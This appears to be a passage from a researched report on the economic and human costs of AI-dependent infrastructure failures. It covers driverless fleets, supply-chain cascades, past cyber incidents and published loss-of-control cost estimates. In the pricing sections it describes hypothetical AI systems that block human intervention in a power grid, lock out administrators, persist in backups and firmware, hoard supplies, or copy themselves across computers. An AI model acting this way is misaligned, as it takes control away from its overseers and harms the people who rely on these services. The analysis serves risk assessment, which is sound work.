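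A disaster could also stop driverless cars from saving lives. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. If a failure that killed 3,000 people led to a five-year ban on all driverless cars, and automation had been saving 30,000 lives a year, the ban would lead to 150,000 deaths, fifty times as many as the failure. Such a ban might be an overreaction, but a government deciding how much to rely on one fleet should expect it.

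People also disagree about whether only the total number of deaths matters morally. Those who think so argue that each death matters equally, whether it happens alone or alongside thousands of others. This is a strong argument for automation, because the 40,000 people who die on the roads each year get little attention. But 400,000 deaths in an hour would do harm that the same number spread over ten years would not, because hospitals would be unable to treat other patients and whole neighbourhoods could lose the people who would normally help them recover.

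The average also doesn't show the benefit of dividing a fleet. Suppose ten million cars run the same software, with a 1% chance each year of a failure that kills 400,000 people. The average is 4,000 deaths a year, fewer than the 6,500 lives the cars save. If the cars were divided into ten fleets with separate software, each with its own 1% chance of a failure that kills 40,000, the average would still be 4,000 deaths a year. But if the fleets fail independently, the chance of losing 400,000 people in one year is almost zero. The drawback is that a disaster would happen about once every ten years instead of once a century.

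## How does a failure spread to supply chains, water and hospitals?

Most of the harm from a driverless fleet crash happens within minutes, but when power, fuel or a widely used program fails, much of the harm reaches people days later, through organisations whose own equipment still works. A hospital with an undamaged building and a full staff may have to send patients away because a delivery of diesel hasn't arrived.

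### How stocks buy time

Water companies need electricity for their pumps, and so do fuel stations. Power plants need fuel and communications. Hospitals need all of these, as well as drugs and oxygen. An organisation's stock of each supply decides how long it can carry on when deliveries falter:

time = stock / (hourly use − hourly deliveries)

In an invented example, a hospital has 9,600 litres of diesel, and its generators burn 200 litres an hour during a power cut. Without deliveries, the fuel lasts 48 hours. Deliveries averaging 100 litres an hour would extend that to 96 hours, but the fuel depot needs electricity to load the lorries. The town's water pumps have also stopped, and the hospital's tank holds only enough water for 12 hours. The hospital therefore runs out of water on the first day, when it still has three-quarters of its diesel.

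A shortage in one sector can also disrupt others in ways that make the original shortage worse. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas disabled many power plants, and grid operators cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Some of those customers produced or processed natural gas, so gas-fired power plants got even less fuel. Federal regulators and NERC later found that most of the gas sites they surveyed had no protection from the cuts. Water plants also lost power, and almost half of the Texans surveyed by the University of Houston said they had lost running water. An AI agent choosing which customers to cut off could make the same mistake if its data didn't show what each customer supplied.

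Under the just-in-time approach, companies save money on storage by keeping stocks small and having parts arrive exactly when a factory needs them. Small stocks also make it cheaper to overestimate demand, but they make a disruption more damaging, including for other companies in the chain, according to earlier research cited by Barker and Santos in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*.

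### The inoperability model

Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues (2005), in *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors. I*, set out a way to estimate how far such losses spread. They built on the work of the economist Wassily Leontief, whose tables show how much each industry buys from the others. The US government publishes tables of this kind, so researchers don't have to guess every number. The model is:

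q = A∗q + c∗

- q lists the inoperability of each sector, meaning the share of its planned output that it fails to deliver. A sector working normally has a value of 0, and one that has stopped has a value of 1.
- A∗ is a table of how much the sectors depend on one another. Each entry gives the share of one sector's inoperability that passes to another.
- c∗ is the disturbance from outside. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) treats it as a direct loss of function from an accident or attack. Barker and Santos use it for a fall in what final customers buy.

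The following example uses c∗ for a direct loss. An attack removes 30% of the power sector's function. Manufacturing depends on power by 0.6, and power depends on manufacturing by 0.1, because power plants need spare parts. The two equations are:

power = 0.1 × manufacturing + 0.3

manufacturing = 0.6 × power

In the first round, manufacturing loses 0.6 × 30% = 18%. As a result, the power sector loses another 1.8%, so manufacturing loses about 1.1% more, and so on in ever smaller steps. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the total losses directly, which are 0.3 / (1 − 0.06), or 32%, for power and 19% for manufacturing.

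Power's final loss is only two percentage points larger than its initial loss, because 6% of the loss returns to it on each pass through the loop. If power's dependence on manufacturing were 0.5, power would end 43% below normal and manufacturing 26% below. Feedback matters most when two sectors depend heavily on each other, as gas and electricity did in Texas.

### What the model leaves out

The basic model gives the final losses but not how long they take to arrive. Barker and Santos describe a version in which each sector moves part of the way towards its final loss every day. If it moves a fifth of the way, as in their examples, manufacturing in the case above would be only 3.6% below normal after one day. Engineers who restored power quickly would prevent most of the losses in other sectors.

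Barker and Santos then added stocks of finished goods. In one of their examples, an industry that normally produces $2 million of goods a day suddenly loses 15% of its capacity, and a smaller industry depends on it. Over 30 days of gradual recovery, the two industries together lose $2.15 million. If the first industry has $400,000 of finished goods in stock, they lose $1.64 million. The $400,000 stock prevents more than $500,000 of losses because it also protects the second industry. An electricity company can't store much of its product, but backup generators do a similar job.

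The basic model also leaves out substitution. A factory that loses one supplier can often buy from another, perhaps at a higher price, and the other supplier gains. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) notes that computable general equilibrium models can include substitution. These models need much more data, including estimates of how easily each industry can switch.

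Fixed proportions make the model overstate some losses and understate others. If power and manufacturing in the example each lost all their function directly, the equations would put their total losses at an impossible 117% and 170%, respectively, because the model counts some of the same damage twice. A part that makes up 1% of a car's cost can stop the whole assembly line, but a table based on spending may make that dependence look trivial.

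Researchers still use the model for real disasters. *Modeling Interdependencies of Critical Infrastructures after Hurricane Sandy*, by Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues, applied it to the New York area. The model helps identify which sectors depend on which, but forecasting losses also requires details of stocks, alternatives and repair times.

### Five failures that spread

As far as anyone knows, AI caused none of the following failures. They show how problems in one company's computers have reached other people.

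| Failure | What went wrong | Reach | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Destructive software spread through a Ukrainian tax program | Most companies operating in Ukraine, and several multinationals | Days to weeks | More than $10 billion |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | After an attack on its business network, the company shut its pipeline | 45% of the fuel on the US East Coast | Six days | $4.4 million ransom; wider cost unclear |
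| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Attackers locked the systems of a medical payments company | Hospitals and pharmacies across the US | Weeks, and months for some services | About $3.1 billion to its owner in 2024 |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A security company sent out a faulty update | 8.5 million computers | Hours to days | $5.4 billion to the largest US companies |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | After a cyberattack, the company shut down its own systems | More than 5,000 British organisations | About five weeks without production | £1.9 billion |

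The cost figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which failure was worst. The NotPetya figure is a White House estimate of the total damage, while the Change Healthcare figure covers only the costs to its parent company, UnitedHealth.

### One supplier, many victims

Russian military intelligence launched NotPetya by hiding malicious software in a program that Ukraine's government required for tax reporting. The infection then spread from Ukrainian offices to the worldwide networks of the companies that owned them. EuRepoC (2023), a database of cyber incidents, reports that the attack interrupted banking, power, airports and the metro in Ukraine and stopped work at a port in Mumbai. It also disrupted 17 of the 76 ports that the Danish shipping company Maersk ran, according to Longreads (2018).

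*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) is the best study of how the damage spread. It identifies eight large listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, then uses a database of almost a million trading relationships to find those companies' customers. The eight companies reported about $1.8 billion in costs, while their customers lost about $7.3 billion, four times as much. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2023, gives the same ratio. Since these figures exclude companies in Ukraine, where the attack was worst, the White House's estimate of $10 billion may well be too low.

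The losses fell mainly on customers with few other suppliers, or whose suppliers sold specialised goods that are hard to replace. Those customers used up cash and borrowed from banks, which let them keep investing and employing people. There was no significant effect on the customers' own customers. The losses faded after one step, probably because cash, credit and alternative suppliers absorbed them, whereas in the inoperability model they would have kept spreading in smaller and smaller amounts.

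Working by hand also limited the damage. Maersk took ten days to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, but its volume fell by only 20% because staff handled the rest manually. The advertising company WPP lost just $15 million, partly because it had never fully connected its computer systems.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update to its security software. Windows computers that installed it crashed, then crashed again when they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the failure directly cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

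The update spread in minutes, but repairs took days because crashed computers often couldn't receive the correction over the network and had to be fixed in person. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because the failure also disabled the airline's system for assigning crews. A driverless fleet would have the same problem if a faulty update left its cars unable to receive a correction.

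Change Healthcare was a shared service provider that processed about 15 billion medical transactions a year, including insurance claims and prescriptions. In February 2024 attackers got in through a remote-access system that required only a password, and the company disconnected its systems to contain them. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom, but pharmacies still couldn't check what insurers would pay for, and hospitals couldn't send bills. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to approve treatment. Hospitals still had working wards and stocked pharmacies, but many couldn't quickly switch to another claims processor.

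### When the victim stops the service

Hackers stopped Colonial's fuel pipeline without touching its pumps or valves. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's business network. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told Congress that staff began shutting down the pipeline about an hour later to keep the malicious software from reaching the control network. They closed all 5,500 miles in about fifteen minutes, cutting off about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The pipeline supplied 45% of the East Coast's fuel, according to *Hearing Statement of Chairman Bennie G. Thompson* (2021).

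Drivers made the shortage worse by rushing to fill their tanks. Days later, about 70% of fuel stations in North Carolina had run out, as had about half of those in Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia (BOE Report, 2021). An economist later found that the pipeline shutdown had raised petrol prices far less than early reports suggested (University of Kansas, *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported*, 2021). Price is a poor measure of this kind of harm because it doesn't account for drivers who couldn't buy fuel at all.

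Blount said that even a 1% chance of criminals taking control of the pipeline was enough reason to close it, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). If the chance was 1% and closing the pipeline removed it, the closure made economic sense only if a takeover would have done at least a hundred times as much damage as closing. That is possible for a line carrying 100 million gallons a day, but the control-centre supervisor who ordered the halt had less than an hour to decide. A closure also does most of its harm to people outside the company.

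Colonial could have reopened sooner if it had been better able to run the pipeline by hand. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* reports that Blount told senators many of the older workers who knew how to do this were retiring. Staff ran some sections manually, but executives judged it would be faster to pay the ransom and restart the computers. Fortune (2021) reports that the authorities later recovered most of the $4.4 million.

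Jaguar Land Rover also turned off its own systems after it discovered an attack at the end of August 2025. Its factories stopped, and production began to return only in early October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of cyberattacks, put the loss to the economy at £1.9 billion. It expected more than half to fall on the carmaker and the rest on suppliers, dealers and local businesses. Some suppliers had almost no other customers. Crosignani and his co-authors found no significant effect on suppliers after NotPetya, but most of its victims were working again within days or weeks. Suppliers can often survive a week without orders but may run out of cash after five.

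An operator that suspected an AI agent of misbehaving would have to decide whether to shut down, as Colonial's supervisor did, perhaps with less information. Engineers can wipe an infected computer and reinstall its programs, but they may have no comparable way to show that an AI model is safe to reconnect, especially if they don't know why it misbehaved. A precautionary shutdown could then last until the company replaced the model or found enough people to do its work.

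### If AI agents placed the orders

If companies handed purchasing, routing and stock decisions to agents built on a few AI models, many companies could make the same mistakes at once, whereas today thousands of purchasing managers make different mistakes at different times.

In a hypothetical example, a wholesaler can deliver 12,000 boxes of a medicine a week to 100 pharmacies. Each pharmacy normally orders 100 boxes, but its buyer has a one-in-ten chance each week of misreading the news and ordering 200. If the buyers err independently, total orders average 11,000 and exceed 12,000 only about once in 1,200 weeks. If the buyers are copies of one AI agent reading the same news, they all err together, and orders total 20,000 in about one week in ten and 10,000 in the others. In a 20,000-box week, a wholesaler that serves customers in order of arrival would fill 60 orders and leave 40 pharmacies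 with nothing, although it had enough medicine to fill every pharmacy's normal order. Panic buying during the Colonial Pipeline shutdown produced much the same result without any AI.

Agents that all make the same decision could also weaken the protection that alternative suppliers gave NotPetya's victims. If one port closes and every routing agent picks the same second port, that port may fill up while a third has room. Agents could also notice the queue and try elsewhere within seconds, faster than people would. The danger is greater for decisions that take days to reverse, such as where to send a ship.

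People set a fairly low standard for managing supply chains. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman of MIT reported on a game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Customers' demand for beer rises once and then stays level, but orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. The teams' costs averaged about ten times the lowest possible, mainly because players forgot about beer they had already ordered and ordered more.

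AI agents have made similar mistakes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine for long periods, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, often after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Those models are now well out of date, so current ones probably fail less often. Each run also involved only one small business, so the experiment can't show what happens when many agents compete for the same goods.

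Using agents from different AI companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models were answering test questions rather than ordering supplies, but the result is a reason to doubt that agents from three companies would judge a coming shortage independently.

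A misaligned agent could cause a shortage without making this kind of mistake. If a hospital trained its purchasing agent to avoid ever running out of saline, the agent might learn to hoard it. The hospital's records would show no shortages while its neighbours went short. If they all used the same agent, each would try to hoard. Limiting how much an agent can increase an order would help in both cases. If the 100 pharmacies' agents needed a person's approval to order more than 20% above normal, their combined orders could not exceed the wholesaler's 12,000 boxes without that approval.

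### When the AI supplier disappears

A government order can also cause many AI-dependent companies to fail at the same time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

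This was a legal decision, and the models had not malfunctioned. But for customers the effect was like that of the Change Healthcare attack, because a service that many organisations used stopped for all of them at once. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are mainly concerned with cyber defence, consider dependence on foreign models more a future danger than a present one, and expect the danger to grow as the models become more capable.

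A company whose AI purchasing agents stopped working could switch to another model if it had tested one beforehand. Otherwise its staff would have to place the orders themselves. Maersk managed that for ten days in 2017 with people who had been doing the same work on computers the week before. A company that had left the work to agents for several years might no longer employ anyone who knew the suppliers.

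## How much money could be lost?

Estimates of the cost of a single large infrastructure failure range from a few billion dollars to more than $10 trillion. The failures differ in size, but the estimates also count different losses, so two estimates for the same blackout can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the published work is about electricity.

### The value of lost load

The simplest method multiplies the electricity that customers didn't get by the value of lost load, the estimated economic loss for each unit of electricity not delivered:

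loss = electricity not delivered × value of lost load

Economists can estimate the value of electricity lost in an outage by asking customers what they would pay to avoid one, or by dividing an economy's output by the electricity it uses. Dividing annual American output of $29.18 trillion by electricity sales of 3,874 terawatt-hours gives about $7,500 per megawatt-hour. A megawatt-hour is roughly what one American uses in a month, including a share of what offices and factories use. Surveys can give much higher values for short outages. In 2024, Texas's utility regulator adopted $35,000 per megawatt-hour for planning.

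The cost of each megawatt-hour not supplied depends on how long the power is off. Suppose a factory uses one megawatt-hour an hour. A power cut ruins $20,000 of half-finished goods at once and then costs $5,000 an hour in lost production. A one-hour cut therefore costs $25,000 per megawatt-hour, and a ten-hour cut costs $7,000 per megawatt-hour. By the third day the managers may have hired a generator, which reduces the hourly loss, but by the third week customers may have left for good, which increases it. Most surveys cover outages lasting hours, so they miss both changes.

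### Modelling the whole economy

Economy-wide models compare total output over several years with and without the failure. They can include losses at companies that never lost power, such as a factory waiting for parts, as well as recovery, such as a factory running extra shifts to catch up. But the modeller has to assume how far investment and consumer confidence would fall after a disaster that has never happened, and those assumptions can affect the estimate more than the blackout itself.

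For short outages the two methods should give similar answers, because losses have little time to spread. For long outages, the value of lost load can be much too low. After the Texas freeze of February 2021, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the value of the lost load at $4.3 billion, but also cited early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the state's direct and indirect losses. The larger figures include burst pipes and other damage, some of which the cold would have caused even without the outage.

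Such an estimate can also be too high when people have warning, because they give up their least important uses of electricity first. From June 2001 to February 2002, Brazil's government made most customers cut their electricity use by about a fifth because the reservoirs behind the country's dams were low. The economy still grew by more than 1% in 2001. A blackout without warning would do far more damage per megawatt-hour, because it would cut off hospitals as well as swimming pools.

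### The "Business Blackout" scenario

The best-known economy-wide estimate comes from *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In its scenario, hackers damage 50 generators and cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. The American economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Insurance Journal. Insurers pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion, depending on the version. That is less than a tenth of the loss, and businesses, households and governments bear the rest.

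In the middle version, engineers restore half the supply within three days and 90% within three weeks. Cambridge's researchers estimate direct losses of $130 billion and a total of $544 billion over five years. More than three-quarters of the total comes from knock-on effects.

A third estimate uses the value of lost load, a dollar value for each megawatt-hour that customers go without. If supply returned steadily between those dates, the blackout would be equivalent to all 93 million people losing power for about 7.7 days, or some 710 million person-days. The average American accounts for about 32 kilowatt-hours a day, so customers would go without about 23 million megawatt-hours. Other researchers have used values of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour for long outages, which would put the loss at $230 billion to $340 billion. That is about twice the direct losses and about half the five-year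 total.

GovAI's $100 billion scenario, in which 100 million people lose power for a week, involves about the same number of person-days without power as Cambridge's scenario. Cambridge's five-year method would put the cost of GovAI's scenario at more than $500 billion, so anyone who sets a limit in dollars also has to choose how to count losses.

One weakness of Cambridge's figures is that they include lost sales, which are larger than lost income. If a shop fails to sell a $100 coat that cost it $70, it still has the coat and has lost $30. The total also depends on repairs taking weeks. If all 93 million people got their power back after a day, the direct loss would be about $17 billion at the same rate per person-day. The scenario also assumes that an attack destroys 50 generators, and no publicly known cyberattack has come close to that.

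### Ports and payments

Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre have since estimated the losses from failures in other systems. In a 2019 scenario, a computer virus carried by ships scrambles the cargo records of 15 ports in Asia. The world economy loses $110 billion, about 92% of it uninsured. In a 2023 scenario, attackers disrupt a major payments system, and the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years. Losses in different versions of that scenario range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

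The payments loss is larger partly because it is worldwide, but it is still less than 1% of what the world would produce in those five years. These scenarios describe what could happen if an attack succeeded, so they aren't forecasts. Lloyd's gains when companies worry about uninsured losses, although Cambridge's researchers did the modelling.

### How Apollo Research priced a loss of control

None of those scenarios involves a misaligned AI. Stix and colleagues tried to price some that do. For six of the 12 loss-of-control scenarios they considered concrete enough, they borrowed a published estimate for a similar disaster, and for the other six they made a rough calculation of their own. The cheapest, at $3 billion, is an AI that hacks into financial systems and steals from them. The most expensive are four that end in human extinction, at $543.5 trillion each. (A footnote gives $30 billion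 as the lowest figure, but two scenarios in their table cost less than that.)

Apollo's price for extinction is the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000. American transport officials use about $13 million per life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, eight billion lives would be worth almost 200 times Apollo's extinction price. The difference hardly matters for extinction, since nobody would be left to bear the cost. It matters more for a pandemic that kills 25 to 35% of humanity, which Apollo prices at $120 trillion using the same $50,000 per life.

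### Three months of blackouts

In the first of the two infrastructure scenarios, utilities hand control of the grid to AI systems that turn out to pursue the wrong target. The systems impose blackouts to balance supply and demand, and restrict battery production because batteries add to demand. By 2028, some block human intervention.

Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. At the low end, this is 82 million megawatt-hours, which they valued at $10,000 each, for a loss of $0.82 trillion. (They write "billion", but their numbers give trillions.) At the high end, it is 246 million megawatt-hours at $15,000 each, or $3.69 trillion. They took the average, $2.26 trillion.

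Those values per megawatt-hour come from outages of 8 to 16 hours. In the high case, losing 15% of its electricity for three months would cost the United States about $2.2 trillion, or 30% of its output in that period. Brazil's economy kept growing even though the country lost a larger share of its electricity for longer. But Brazilians knew how much they had to save and could choose how, while people in this scenario would face blackouts of unpredictable length from a system that resists correction. The estimate could be too high if the blackouts became routine enough to plan around, and too low if they damaged equipment or disrupted water and fuel.

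### Two hurricanes

In the second scenario, mentioned earlier, an AI cybersecurity system that treats human delays as a risk locks out administrators and slows hospitals and ports. It persists in backups and in the basic software built into devices.

Stix and colleagues judged that this would cost about as much as a severe hurricane that hit the whole country. Their upper estimate, $25.4 trillion, is based on Hurricane Maria, which closed ports in Puerto Rico in 2017 and left people without electricity for months. Maria did $90 billion of damage, equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's yearly output, and the upper estimate is the same share of American output. Their lower estimate, $1.28 trillion, scales up Hurricane Sandy's effect on 22 million people in New York and New Jersey to the whole American population. The average of the two is $13.3 trillion, almost half of yearly American output.

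The comparison works fairly well for closed ports and struggling hospitals, but hurricanes also flood houses and tear off roofs. An AI that locked out administrators would leave most buildings standing, so both figures are probably too high. Scaling by output rather than by population also raises the upper figure. Maria did about $27,000 of damage per Puerto Rican, and the same amount per American would total about $9 trillion.

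Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. When one estimate is twenty times the other, the ordinary average is about half the larger one, and the smaller one barely affects it. The geometric mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as equally large errors, would be $5.7 trillion. Reporting either average would hide the fact that nobody knows whether this scenario would cost $1 trillion or $20 trillion.

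### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Stix and colleagues used these prices to sort AI failures into three degrees. A deviation, such as an AI agent buying something without permission, causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to stop, but people eventually stop it. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 priced scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

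Stix and colleagues drew the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. They took the $1 billion threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to define when a cyberattack on data became a national event, and adjusted it for inflation. But the department set a lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and that would have been the more natural choice for power grids and ports.

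The three degrees depend on two properties. Severity is how many people a failure affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to interrupt the damage it has already set off. Stix and colleagues couldn't price persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both and converted it to a score:

score = 100 × log(dollars) / log(550 trillion)

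A $1.4 billion loss scores 62, the two infrastructure scenarios score 84 and 89, and extinction scores 100. Each of the 12 scenarios has the same score for severity and persistence, so they all lie on one diagonal line, and the chart adds no information beyond a list of prices.

Stix and colleagues argue that failures which are harder to stop usually last longer and cost more. This is often true, with important exceptions. If an AI had sent CrowdStrike's faulty update, the $5.4 billion cost would put the incident above the threshold for a bounded loss of control, even though the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. An AI that copied itself across thousands of computers and did nothing expensive for two years would count only as a deviation, even though nobody could remove it. A government would want to know about the second case much sooner than its low cost would imply. Persistence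 would be better measured by the number of hours people needed to regain control.

### SaferAI's risk models

A price for a disaster doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published by the non-profit SaferAI in December 2025, tries to estimate that for nine kinds of cyberattack. Two are attacks on infrastructure by highly capable groups, one on a utility with about 500,000 customers and the other on the much larger utility described earlier. Each model has the same form:

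expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an example with invented numbers, five groups each make two attempts a year, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $2 billion of damage. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the expected loss would be about five times as large, or $1 billion a year. Modest increases in all four factors can therefore matter more than a large increase in one.

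To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the researchers divided it into steps from a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so they multiplied the chances for each step. They first estimated each factor without useful AI, from past cases and expert review, and then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems of a given difficulty, such as finding real flaws in software. Finally, they drew thousands of random values from the ranges the estimators gave, which produced a spread of possible losses as well as an average.

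Nine human specialists made the estimates for only one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the others, including both infrastructure models, a language model made the estimates by playing five invented experts. One human specialist checked those answers for implausible values.

In both infrastructure models, the AI of late 2025 somewhat increased the expected loss, and an AI that could solve all the test problems increased it further. The simulated experts thought the 2025 AI gave little help with sophisticated attacks on the large utility, but that the stronger AI probably would help. With the stronger AI, more attackers tried to attack the large utility, but the number of successful attacks rose more at the small one. The researchers published the size of these effects only as charts, without printed values.

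They also advise, with good reason, against using their exact numbers to make decisions. For the ransomware model, where both groups gave answers, the human experts' estimates of AI's effect were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the same is true of infrastructure, the models understate the danger. But the models also assume that attackers have an AI with no working safeguards and that defenders don't improve, which overstates it.

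The researchers also note that rare, very large losses may account for much of the expected damage, but that experts find it hard to allow for these losses when they estimate an average. This is a greater problem for power grids than for ransomware, because a blackout can spread. The models also cover only misuse, so they leave out an AI that harms a grid it was deployed to run.

### A yearly average and a single disaster

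*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $10 million in harm, apparently per year, through disruption of critical infrastructure. This is far less than the trillions in other estimates, but it is an average over years in which mostly nothing happens. One $100 billion blackout every 10,000 years would produce the same average, as would one $1 billion blackout every century.

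The figure mostly reflects the paper's assumption that such an AI gives little help with state-level operations, which need rare access, long-term stealth and a strategic motive. The paper assumes that 0.2% of the extra attempts would succeed. If 2% did, the harm would be $100 million.

Experts asked directly give far more alarming answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. If every such catastrophe were a financial loss of that size, the expected loss would be at least $2 billion a year, 200 times the other paper's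 figure. The comparison is unfair because the survey's category also covers biological weapons and many other dangers, and Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. Still, the gap suggests that experts know much less about how likely a disaster is than about what it would cost.

### The blackout estimates side by side

Dividing each loss by the number of person-days makes the scenarios easier to compare. For partial blackouts, the table counts people as if some had lost all power and the rest had lost none.

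| Estimate | People without power | Days | Total loss | Loss per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout, US part | 40 million | 1 (assumed average) | $4–10 billion | $100–250 |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 7 | $100 billion | $143 |
| *Business Blackout*, middle version, direct losses | 93 million | 7.7 (average) | $130 billion | $180 |
| *Business Blackout*, middle version, five-year total | 93 million | 7.7 (average) | $544 billion | $760 |
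| Stix and colleagues, grid scenario, low | 39 million | 91 | $0.82 trillion | $230 |
| Stix and colleagues, grid scenario, high | 118 million | 91 | $3.69 trillion | $340 |

The scenario with the locked-out administrators doesn't fit in the table because it has no stated length. Its estimated losses total $3,800 to $75,000 per American.

American output is now about $235 per person per day, so GovAI's figure amounts to losing about 60% of normal output while the power is off. In 2015 output was roughly $155 per person per day, so the five-year total in *Business Blackout* amounts to almost five days' output for every day without power. Most of that loss would have to come after power was restored.

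The 2003 figures, from the joint American and Canadian task force, are the only ones in the table for a real event. They equal about one to two days' output, at 2003 levels, for each day without power. At the same ratio today, GovAI's scenario would cost roughly $150 billion to $380 billion, so $100 billion may be too low for a blackout of that size. The ratio is uncertain because the average outage in 2003 may have been shorter or longer than a day.

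### What a fleet failure could cost

Stopping a driverless fleet would cost little by comparison. If Waymo's passengers take 500,000 rides a week at an assumed average of $20, a week's suspension would cost the company about $10 million in fares. If a stoppage delayed a million people by two hours, and their time is worth $20 an hour, that would add $40 million.

Crashes would cost far more, mostly because of the deaths. The earlier estimate for Waymo's present fleet, which assumed that every moving car failed, was 9 to 180 deaths, or a loss of about $120 million to $2.3 billion at $13 million per life. If four million cars in a hypothetical fleet of ten million crashed, replacing them at $40,000 each would cost $160 billion. The 20,000 to 400,000 deaths would add $260 billion to $5.2 trillion, which puts the worst case in the same range as the losses from Apollo's blackouts. A fleet could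 do that damage in minutes, but it would have to be thousands of times larger than any that exists.

### How large a loss do safety rules have in mind?

AI companies and governments have set their own thresholds for serious harm, and these vary by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Threshold | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025), catastrophic risk | More than $1 billion of property damage | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
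| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), severe harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Thousands dead or gravely injured |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic harm | More than $100 billion | More than a million dead |

Anthropic used almost the same figures as OpenAI in the first version of its own policy in 2023, which it has since rewritten.

At GovAI's figure of $143 per person per day, a million people without power for a week would lose $1 billion. Reaching OpenAI's threshold, taken as $200 billion, would require a blackout affecting 100 million people for two weeks. The largest blackouts so far, including those of 2003 and 2025, would fall far short of that.

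A blackout might not meet California's threshold even if it cost several billion dollars, because SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property. Spoiled food and burnt-out transformers would presumably qualify, but income lost from a week of closed offices might not. The law also covers only certain kinds of incident, such as an AI carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A blackout caused by a bad forecast would probably fall outside it.

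For a driverless fleet, the number of people hurt would matter before the financial loss. If all of Waymo's moving cars crashed, more than 50 people would very probably die or suffer serious injuries, even if the property damage stayed well below $1 billion.

The thresholds also imply very different trade-offs between money and lives. California's figures equate one death or serious injury with $20 million. OpenAI's equate one with about $100 million, if 2,000 people correspond to $200 billion. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, a million deaths correspond to $100 billion, or only $100,000 each. On that scale, a fleet disaster that killed 400,000 people would be "severe" rather than catastrophic unless it also destroyed enough property, while a blackout that killed nobody and cost $101 billion would be catastrophic. A company that relied on the dollar figure alone would prepare for the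 blackout and overlook the crashes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

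## How many people could die when infrastructure fails?

Most people killed by blackouts die of ordinary causes such as heart disease, so officials rarely connect their deaths with the power cut. New York's health department attributed six deaths to the 2003 blackout, according to Fox News. A later study of the city's death records put the number at about 90.

### How a power cut kills

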